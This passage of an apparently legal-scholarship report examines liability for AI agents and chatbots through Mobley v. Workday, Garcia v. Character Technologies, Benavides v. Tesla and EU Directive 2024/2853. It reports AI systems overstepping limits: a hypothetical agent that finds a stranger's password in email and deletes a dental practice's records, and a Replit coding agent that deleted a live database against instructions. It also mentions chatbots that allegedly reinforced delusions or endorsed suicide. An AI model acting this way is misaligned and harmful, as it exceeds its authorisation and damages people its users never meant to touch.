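The case has since grown, but there has been no ruling on whether Workday discriminated. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over who had used the platform since September 2020. They join the collective action only if they sign up. Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to leave its victims uninformed. The standard for certification is low at this stage, and a defendant can ask the judge to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence.

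In July 2025, Judge Lin refused to remove some workers from the collective, as Elletson (2025) reports in *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias*. In March 2026, she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, according to HR Dive (2026). In June, she let claims under California law continue. Workday had objected that the state's law does not protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state, but Lin allowed the claims because of what allegedly happened at the company's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

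More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break it up. The plaintiffs also want her to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which Workday says could take in millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

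If Workday is right about the evidence, the plaintiffs could lose even though Lin's reading of "agent" is sound. Workday also argues that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, so a court could judge agency only job by job. This is a practical weakness in the theory, because Workday is liable as an agent only if employers delegated decisions to it, and one employer may follow its scores closely while another ignores them. Lin answered in 2025 that everyone in the group shared the question of whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, however much weight each employer gave it. She will now have to apply a stricter standard to a fuller record. Either side could ask the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal her decision on the classes early, but that appeal would mostly concern whether the applicants can sue together.

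### Can the same software be a tool and make its vendor an agent?

The Ninth Circuit's holding that Perplexity's shopping assistant is "a tool, not a person" would not help Workday much. Lin held that Workday, which is a legal person, may be an agent because of the work its software does. She did not hold that the software is a person. A company can be someone's legal agent even if its software is a tool, just as a surveyor who uses a measuring device can be a client's agent.

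The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than the labels they used. The Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the one who acted, even though Perplexity's servers chose each step of a purchase. Lin's reason for holding Workday responsible was that its software allegedly helped to choose among applicants. Applied to shopping, her approach would suggest that Perplexity acts for its customers, since it performs a task they would otherwise do themselves. Perplexity came close to publicly accepting that description when it defended the customer's right to "hire labor".

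The statutes explain much of the difference. The Ninth Circuit read a criminal statute narrowly under the rule of lenity. Courts read discrimination law broadly to protect its intended beneficiaries, and Congress wrote the word "agent" into it. The rulings would conflict only if a judge applied either label outside its statute, as a general fact about AI. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not require trial judges to call hiring software a mere tool.

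### Florida's dangerous cars

A court can also make an owner pay without deciding whether anyone was an agent. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), Florida's highest court held a company liable for a collision caused by someone driving its car with its permission. Under ordinary agency law, the injured person would have had to show that the driver was on company business. The court avoided that requirement by classifying the car as a dangerous instrumentality, meaning something peculiarly dangerous in use, though harmless when parked. An owner who lets someone else drive such a vehicle on the road must pay for the harm that person's careless driving causes.

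The rule is still in force more than a century later. Florida's courts extended it to golf carts in 1984 and farm tractors in 2012. In 1999 the legislature capped what private owners owe, in most cases, when someone borrows their car. Congress ended this form of liability for car rental companies in 2005.

Most other states took different approaches. In many, an owner pays only if the driver was working for the owner or if lending the car was itself careless. Some legislatures, including those of New York and California, made owners liable by statute. The early ruling thus had a lasting effect in Florida, whose courts were bound by it, but little effect elsewhere. This resembles the state-by-state differences that Niblett and colleagues found in construction law. It is less clear that Florida is locked into the rule, because the judges who extended it to golf carts 64 years later may simply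 have agreed with it, and the legislature could have abolished it when it set the cap.

In Florida, a car owner who lets someone else drive is liable for harm the driver carelessly causes. A court could adapt this rule to AI agents by holding whoever deploys one with the power to spend money liable for what it does. But the Florida rule depends on the driver being at fault, and an AI agent is not a person who can be at fault, so the court would have to decide what standard the agent's behaviour must meet. The rule would also cover very different risks, because one agent may book restaurant tables while another manages a company's payroll.

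### What scholars expect from agency law

Scholars writing about AI often use agency law to identify problems rather than to decide cases. Kolt discusses an AI agent that is given $100,000 and told to turn it into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. For human agents, agency law has long dealt with such gaps through rules on authority, disclosure, loyalty and delegation.

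Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work as well on software. A commission may not change how a program pursues its goal, a supervisor may be unable to follow thousands of rapid actions, and it is unclear how anyone would fine or shame a program. He wants AI agents to take account of people other than their users, their operation to be more visible, and liability to be shared among those who design, operate and use them.

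Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, are more optimistic because they think engineering can partly replace legal sanctions. They use agency law to specify which harms to avoid. Much online commerce runs through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let one program make only certain requests of another. An interface that refused any payment above $500 would have blocked the cartridge order before a dispute arose, which a lawsuit against a human assistant could not do. But this protection works only if the software uses such an interface, and Perplexity's assistant shops through pages designed for people. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of an agent's duty of loyalty, and they want developers to build loyalty into training.

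The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Inyoung Cheong and others, argues that loyalty is the hardest part of agency law to transfer to AI. A human agent must put one principal's interests first, but an AI agent follows rules from the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product, and the user. Complete loyalty to the user would also be a problem, because the software would then help with crimes. The paper considers several ways of assigning the legal roles, and the table applies them to shopping.

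| Possible arrangement | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The software is the customer's legal agent | It cannot consent to the role or pay for its mistakes |
| The developer is the customer's agent and the software is its subagent | A subagent must be personally liable and put the customer first, and software cannot reliably do either |
| The developer is the customer's agent and answers for everything the software does | This is the only version the paper considers plausible, but the developer's terms may limit the customer's rights |
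| The software belongs to the seller | It serves the seller, and the customer is an outsider |

Cheong's paper also argues that liability cannot discipline a model, which has no money or reputation to lose. This is a better argument against suing software than against agency law as a whole. Employers have long had to pay for accidents their employees cause at work, partly because the employer can change how that work is done. Similarly, a developer that has to pay can retrain its model or restrict what the model may do.

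Who counts as the legal agent would matter most when the customer never notices that anything went wrong. A person who buys on a customer's behalf and secretly takes commissions from a shop breaches the duty of loyalty and can be made to hand the money over. When an AI shopping assistant favours sellers that pay its developer, the customer could make the same claim only if the developer is her legal agent. *Mobley* offers her an analogy, because Judge Lin looked at the task a company had taken over and not at how the company described itself. But Lin was interpreting statutes that explicitly mention agents. The customer would have to persuade a court to reach the same result under the common law, probably despite terms of service that deny that the developer is her agent.

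## Liability for harm, from software to AI agents

Contract and agency law mostly concern people who chose to deal with one another. A stranger harmed by an AI agent has to rely on tort law, and American tort law has seldom made software companies pay. Judges ruled for the companies on some questions, but many others never reached court. When the first suits over chatbots began, for example, courts still had largely not decided whether software counts as a product.

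### How software makers came to pay so little

American sales law implies a warranty that goods will be fit for their ordinary use, but it lets sellers disclaim it in writing. Software licences usually disclaim this warranty and often limit damages to the price of the software. After *ProCD*, many courts enforced such terms even against buyers who first saw them after paying.

Washington's highest court took that approach in *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000). A bug in Timberline's program made a building contractor's bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had sent some other customers a newer version. The court still enforced the licence, which capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee.

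A licence cannot bind a stranger who never accepted it. But most software failures cause financial loss or waste time without injuring anyone, and the economic loss rule, which Niblett and colleagues studied in construction cases, generally bars tort claims for purely financial loss. Suing for professional malpractice did not help much either, and in 1979 a federal judge in New Jersey declined to recognise "computer malpractice" as a new tort.

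People with physical injuries had a better chance under product liability law. Its strict form requires them to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) addressed whether strict liability covers information. Two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The Ninth Circuit held that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, because the threat of strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

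### What no court decided

*Winter* left open whether software is a product. The judges accepted earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They added that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for might also be a product. That remark was *obiter dictum*, but it favoured injured users, not the software industry.

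Few later cases tested it. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty control software, gave massive overdoses to six patients. Victims and their families settled their lawsuits, so no court ruled on the software. People injured by a software-controlled machine could also sue over the machine instead of the software. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota after expert witnesses blamed faulty software for a car's fatal acceleration, and nobody had to decide whether the code itself was a product.

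In 2023, families suing the company behind Snapchat relied mainly on *Winter*. The company's lawyer told the Los Angeles judge that no American case had ever treated an intangible app as a product and that this case would be the first to do so. Even if she was right, a lack of rulings for injured users is different from a line of rulings against them. Lawyers who expected to lose such cases had little reason to bring them, and the shortage of cases then looked like evidence of a rule. The difference matters for path dependence because a court that wanted to hold a software maker liable for a physical injury had few binding precedents to overrule or distinguish.

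### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023, grew attached to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution protects the chatbots' words as speech and that the app is a service, not a product.

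Judge Conway let nearly all the claims continue in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). She was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbots' output is speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which the Constitution protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Because she limited her ruling to this stage, they could still argue later, with more evidence, that the output is speech.

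To decide whether the app was a product, Conway separated Garcia's allegations about what the chatbots wrote, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from those about how the company had built the app. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

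This follows the distinction in *Winter*, but that distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a book. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the alleged design defects. A publisher's decision to print a dangerous book also makes the reader's injury possible, so the same reasoning could turn most complaints about content into complaints about design. In a language model, the same training shapes both the content and the style of the output. A character's claim to be a real person is false content, but it may also result from how the company designed the character.

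Conway's supporting authorities were also fairly weak, and included two that did not bind her. In the first, a 2022 decision, a Florida trial judge treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. The second was a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties ended the case before any judge adopted the recommendation.

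In July 2025 Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the product ruling. Galanter's theory predicts that a repeat player will settle before a damaging ruling. Here the defendants settled afterwards, which stopped the ruling from gaining authority on appeal but left it available for other plaintiffs to cite.

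Lawyers disagree about how much the order changed. The title of a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, overstates one trial judge's ruling on the pleadings. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a firm that often defends manufacturers, treats the question as still open. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the order to attract more suits and warned that early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope".

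### The chatbot rulings of 2026

On 3 February 2026, the California Superior Court coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review reports that there are twelve, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Coordination makes it more likely that a single judge will decide whether ChatGPT is a product for many families at once, so the first California ruling on that question could be unusually influential even without an appeal.

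Most of the other 2026 rulings on chatbot injuries settled procedural questions. One involved Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case, and Courthouse News reports that he accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

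In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Such cases are difficult for plaintiffs because a person committed the final act. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence claims will probably depend largely on causation.

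A plaintiff can also win without persuading a court that software is a product. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who manages California's social media addiction cases, held that the platforms are not products under product liability law but let negligence claims continue. In January 2026, Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026) rejected Meta's attempt to end the claims of a young woman known as K.G.M. Her case then went to the Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and Google. A ruling that a chatbot is a service would therefore protect the company that runs it from product liability claims, but not from negligence claims.

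### Benavides v. Tesla

A car is clearly a product, so the issue in *Benavides v. Tesla* was how far a maker is liable when a user trusts automation too much. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

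Judge Beth Bloom let claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes some of the evidence in her opinion, including a 2016 video, staged by Tesla, with the message that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

In August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. It assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover a loss. Tesla's total came to about $243 million.

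In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, another outside group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the driver was mainly to blame. That does not follow, since a company with a minority share of the fault can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

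The attorneys general of three states want the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The second, narrower request may have a better chance, but its effect depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, while a cap of three times the full $129 million would not reduce the award.

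Tesla won jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, but it has settled several cases since the *Benavides* verdict. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a fatal 2023 collision with a fire engine. The judge in that case had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. The settlements keep these cases from producing more verdicts while the appeal is undecided.

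The division of fault in *Benavides* matters for AI agents whose developers rely on users to supervise them. A developer that asks users to approve each important step, while advertising that its software needs no attention, could face the same argument that persuaded the Miami jury. Telling users on a settings page to stay alert may not protect the developer.

### An agent deletes a stranger's records

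Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent to reduce its online storage bill. The agent searches the firm's email and finds a password that a dental practice once sent to its accountants. It logs in to the practice's storage, mistakes the patient records for duplicates and deletes them. Neither the firm nor the developer had imagined that it would look for passwords in old messages. The practice spends $30,000 restoring the records and loses $20,000 from cancelled appointments.

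To succeed in negligence against the developer, the practice must prove four things:

1. Duty: the developer had to take reasonable care to protect people like the practice from this kind of harm.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
3. Causation: the loss would not have happened without the careless conduct, and the two are closely enough connected.
4. Damage: the law compensates this kind of loss.

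Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and causation, and judges do not always ask about it in the same way. In Florida, a duty arises from a "generalized and foreseeable risk" to others, a 1992 standard that Conway applied in *Garcia*. Software that can log in to accounts and delete files clearly creates a general risk to other people's data. Developers have also had warnings, such as in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing.

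Breach depends on what precautions the developer could have taken. Judge Learned Hand suggested a formula in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Suppose one task in two million ends in a wrongful deletion that costs $50,000 on average, so *P* × *L* is 2.5 cents per task. The developer could make the agent ask before it deletes anything outside the user's own accounts. If that situation arises in one task in 1,000 and each question takes 25 cents' worth of the user's attention, *B* is 0.025 cents per task, a hundredth of the expected loss. If the question would usually prevent the deletion, leaving it out would be careless. If the agent asked 20 questions in every task, *B* would be $5, or 200 times the expected loss, and a reasonable developer could leave them out.

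The formula gives a clear answer here only because the numbers are invented. In a real case, most of the evidence about *P* would be in the developer's test records, and the practice would have to obtain it through the lawsuit.

The unforeseen route to the harm matters again when courts consider causation. They generally ask whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct risky, not whether anyone could have predicted each step. The developer would therefore describe the risk narrowly, as an agent finding a dentist's password in an accountant's email, while the practice would describe it broadly, as an agent deleting files without authorisation. The broad description is closer to how courts usually treat ordinary accidents, but no rule fixes how general the description must be. California's AB 316 does not settle this question either. It bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously,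 but the developer can still argue that the harm was too remote.

The practice has two advantages over the families suing OpenAI. The agent itself deleted the records, so the loss did not depend on any person's later decision. The developer would also find it hard to argue that a deletion is protected speech.

The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which limits tort claims for purely financial loss and will probably bar this claim unless the records count as property. Courts have disagreed on a similar question about data when interpreting insurance contracts. In 2000 a federal judge in Arizona held that an insurance policy for physical damage covered a company's loss of computer programming. In 2003 the Fourth Circuit held that damage to data and software was not damage to "tangible property" under a different policy.

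If the practice overcomes that obstacle, a jury might still reduce its damages because the practice emailed a password and kept no backup. If the jury assigned 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 20 percent to the accounting firm and 30 percent to the practice, the practice would recover at most $35,000 of its $50,000 loss in most states.

### Was the agent defective?

A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the developer's conduct. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases, rely on this test. The test is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a ladder, because people do not yet have settled expectations of agents. The dental practice had no expectations because it did not know the agent existed. The practice could probably still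 sue, because courts in many states, including Florida, allow claims by bystanders whose injuries a maker could foresee.

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. In practice this is close to Hand's formula, so asking the user before deleting could again serve as the alternative design. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that tests of this kind may fit language models badly, because engineers cannot trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming. The test is easier to apply to an AI agent than to a chatbot, because a court can examine a permission system without understanding the model. A system that confined the agent to accounts the user had named would have prevented the deletion whatever the model tried.

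The practice would also need the court to treat the agent as a product. Conway's distinction helps, because giving software unrestricted access to passwords is clearly a design decision. But strict liability, like negligence, does not generally cover purely financial loss, so the practice would again have to show that its records are property.

### Proposals for adjusting tort law

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and need only small changes to tort law. Uncertain causation, for instance, is familiar from medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that a patient would have recovered with better treatment. Much of the scholarship on these problems instead assumes that AI is too unpredictable for existing law.

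Herbosch's most specific proposal is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Makers are strictly liable for such defects, such as a bottle that left the factory cracked. Courts usually find them by comparing the faulty item with the maker's own design, but it is less obvious what a court would compare training data with. The dental practice would also have to show that better data would have stopped the agent from using the password. Herbosch limits his analysis to systems that perform specific tasks, while agents now on sale accept almost any task a user can do on a computer.

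Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also wants to build on existing law, but he prefers negligence to product liability for the general-purpose models behind today's agents. One of his reasons is that a developer that must pay for every harm, but cannot charge for all the benefits its model brings to society, may hold back a useful system. Negligence allows a court to weigh those wider benefits before deciding whether the developer did something wrong.

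He proposes two changes that would both help the practice. First, developers would owe a duty to avoid causing economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Second, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people may legitimately expect. A person who used someone else's password to delete a dentist's files would probably have committed both a tort and a crime. The developer could answer that the comparison depends on a guilty mind, since an employee who honestly believed the files were the firm's own duplicates would look careless rather than criminal. Whether the practice recovers anything would then depend on how strictly judges applied the analogy.

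*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, addresses developers' defence that nobody could have predicted a harm. It argues that developers should not benefit from their systems' unpredictability, because they choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability. Under its proposal, courts would keep existing rules that favour injured people. Where judges now examine the facts closely to decide whether a duty exists, they would instead apply clear categories that favour the claimant. They would still examine foreseeability closely when considering breach and causation.

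This would shorten the argument about duty but would not affect the developer's best argument, which is about remoteness. The article also applies only to personal injury, so it would cover a patient who received a dangerous drug because the agent had deleted her allergy record, but not the practice's own losses. The claim that unpredictability is a choice is only partly convincing. A developer can restrict what an agent may do, but nobody has yet shown how to build an equally capable model whose behaviour engineers can fully predict.

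For the dental practice, the rule on financial loss matters more than whether the judge says "negligence" or "defect". Of these proposals, Ramakrishnan's addresses that rule most directly. He also warns that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because looking for dangerous behaviour creates records that a claimant can use against them. Better tort rules would not remove that incentive, and he concludes that governments urgently need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

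### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU has legislated on the question that *Garcia* left unsettled. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or on the supplier's servers, so a developer cannot avoid these rules by calling its AI agent a service. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

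Like *Winter*, the directive distinguishes information from products. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the same distinction under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A European court may therefore also have to distinguish an AI system's design from the information it gives.

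A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, and the directive's introductory text says that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Arguing that the harm came about in an unforeseen way would therefore be a weaker defence than in an American negligence case. The maker can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence in some circumstances.

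The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. It can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. Unlike Timberline in its dispute with the contractor, a developer cannot exclude liability under the directive by contract.

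Under the directive, only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. The table applies both legal systems to the dental case, with a set of private photographs added.

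| Loss from the deletion | American tort law | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| The practice's $30,000 for restoring patient records | Doubtful, unless the court treats data as property | Not covered, because the data are professional |
| The practice's $20,000 in lost income | Usually barred if it stands alone | Not covered |
| A patient's injury after her allergy record disappeared | Covered if she proves negligence or a defect | Covered if she proves a defect |
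| A dentist's family photographs in the same storage | Doubtful, for the same reason as the patient records | Covered, including the cost of restoring them |

Under the directive, the dentist could thus be compensated for the photographs but not for the patient records, whose loss closed the practice. The directive also places liability mainly on manufacturers, so the accounting firm that set the agent to work would normally owe nothing under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The practice would have to rely on its own country's contract and fault rules, which differ across the Union.

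## Courts and legislatures compared

The European Union passed legislation that treats software as a product, while American judges are still deciding case by case whether it is one. Whether courts or legislatures should make the first rules about AI agents depends on what people want from those rules. The table compares courts and legislatures on seven criteria, as they usually work in the United States.

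| Criterion | Courts | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the time of decision | Detailed evidence about one dispute, tested by both sides | Hearings and submissions about many situations, with little cross-examination |
| Speed | Months or years, and only after somebody sues and appeals | Months if few people object, otherwise years or never |
| Ease of correction | Later courts can distinguish a ruling at once, but only some can overrule it | A majority can repeal any statute, if it can agree to |
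| Consistency across places | State courts can disagree indefinitely | A federal statute covers the country, and states can copy each other's laws |
| Exposure to organised interests | Frequent litigants influence which cases reach judgment | Lobbyists influence the text |
| Democratic authority | Presidents appoint federal judges for life, while voters choose many state judges | Voters can remove the members |
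| Notice to those affected | A ruling usually covers conduct from before it | A statute usually applies from an announced date |

How much each criterion matters depends on the question. A court can decide who pays for 100 unwanted printer cartridges after they arrive, but it would struggle to create a standard format for every AI agent to identify itself to websites.

### The case for courts

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should very rarely write special rules for a new technology. His argument has six steps:

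1. General law on property, contract, injury and fraud already covers most of what a new technology does.
2. Lawmakers cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write good special rules.
3. Large companies have the money and expertise to shape such rules in their own favour.
4. Officials enforce the rules selectively, sometimes for political or career reasons.
5. Special rules outlast the technology they describe, because repeal is difficult.
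6. Courts avoid most of these problems by applying old principles to real disputes, in which opposing sides present known facts.

The claim that general law is already adequate is convincing for defamation. A publisher can be liable for carelessly communicating a false statement, even if nobody composed the words. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case about a telephone directory that misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI company could similarly be liable if a defective design produced a falsehood, or if the company kept publishing it after learning of the error.

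The claim is weaker where general law offers several answers. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody can trace the error. Dickinson lists four options for the courts. They could leave the loss with the victim, hold the maker strictly liable, presume the maker was careless unless it proves otherwise, or compare the system's record with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause at the same task. He takes this variety as a sign of resilience. But a maker buying insurance, or a victim deciding whether to sue, cannot know which rule applies until a high court chooses one, and later courts may then follow that choice because it came first.

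Some of Dickinson's history of elevators also supports his opponents. He contrasts the ordinary duty of reasonable care, which nineteenth-century courts applied to elevators, with the fussy statutes that followed. Minnesota, for example, required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Yet in 1895 Wisconsin's highest court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. That rule was general law too, and American courts took decades to abandon it. Some of the special statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which look like sensible precautions.

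### What judges do not see

The argument about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and that no central body can collect it. Dickinson applies this to legislatures, but it also applies to appeal courts. A trial judge needs to understand only the dispute at hand, while an appeal court's holding also covers people who had no chance to present their facts. The Ninth Circuit's reading of "access", for example, guides trial judges in nine states, although the evidence before the panel concerned one browser assistant and one shop.

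Judges learn only about harms that somebody litigates. A legislative committee could ask banks how many customers dispute purchases made by AI agents, whereas a judge hearing one customer's claim normally could not.

Dickinson wants legal restrictions to come only after harm occurs. This works best when money can repair the damage and the defendant can pay, but it does little for someone who has died. For losses that are nobody's fault, he recommends private insurance instead of new liability rules. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their business policies, so this coverage may be missing where victims need it.

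A court may also have a poor factual record when it makes its most influential ruling. The *Zeran* judges had no evidence for their predictions about online services. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's assistant also came early, but it allowed for a different finding if fuller evidence emerged, which makes it easier to correct.

Two of Dickinson's arguments are in tension. He prefers broad standards, such as reasonable care or fairness, because they age better than detailed rules. He also fears officials who use their discretion to punish enemies and protect allies. But a ban on "unfair" practices gives an official more discretion than a rule that lists what software must do. Broad standards also give less notice of what the law requires. Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit for cars with a "reasonable and prudent" standard in 1995, and three years later the state's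 highest court struck down the standard because drivers could not tell what it required.

### Does new technology need its own law?

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, made a similar case for general law in a 1996 paper for a conference on the law of cyberspace. He compared the subject to a "law of the horse". Many cases deal with horse sales, people kicked by horses, and veterinary care for horses, but a lawyer who studied only those cases would miss the general rules of sales and injury that connect them. Easterbrook doubted that lawmakers could tailor rules to a technology they barely understood, and he preferred clear general rules that let people make their own bargains.

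Easterbrook also wrote the opinion in *ProCD*, which shows a limit to his advice. He applied ordinary contract law to a software licence, but that law had no settled answer, so he had to choose one. Many other courts adopted his choice, which suggests that a judge can create a special rule for software without announcing one.

In a 1999 reply to Easterbrook, the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, along with social norms, prices, and the design of the physical or digital surroundings. The same ban on selling pornography to children worked much better in shops than online in the 1990s, because shop assistants could usually see that a customer was a child and website operators could not. Lawmakers may have to change the design of the technology to keep an old rule working, for example by encouraging software that signals to websites that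 a user is a child.

Consumer law has a similar problem with AI agents. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent scholarship, Christoph Busch argues that European disclosure rules assume a person will read and weigh product information. That assumption fails when software chooses the product. A court can excuse one buyer from one purchase, but is poorly placed to redesign disclosure for software.

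Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill, the AI AGENT Act, takes roughly Lessig's approach. It would require consumer AI agents to keep records and to act only with documented, limited authorisation that the user can revoke. It would also direct the federal standards institute to identify technical standards for how AI agents prove their identity to websites. Easterbrook's warning still applies, since Congress might choose a standard that engineers soon regret. But the dispute over Perplexity's undisclosed assistant suggests that a common standard would be useful, and neither company could get one by suing the other.

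### How statutes go wrong

Legislatures can create systems that courts cannot, such as the insurance schemes that replaced lawsuits over workplace accidents after 1910. They can also protect people before anyone is hurt. But legislation has its own failures, including rules written only for the technology of the day. For example, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some of their own errors but probably not those of their AI agents.

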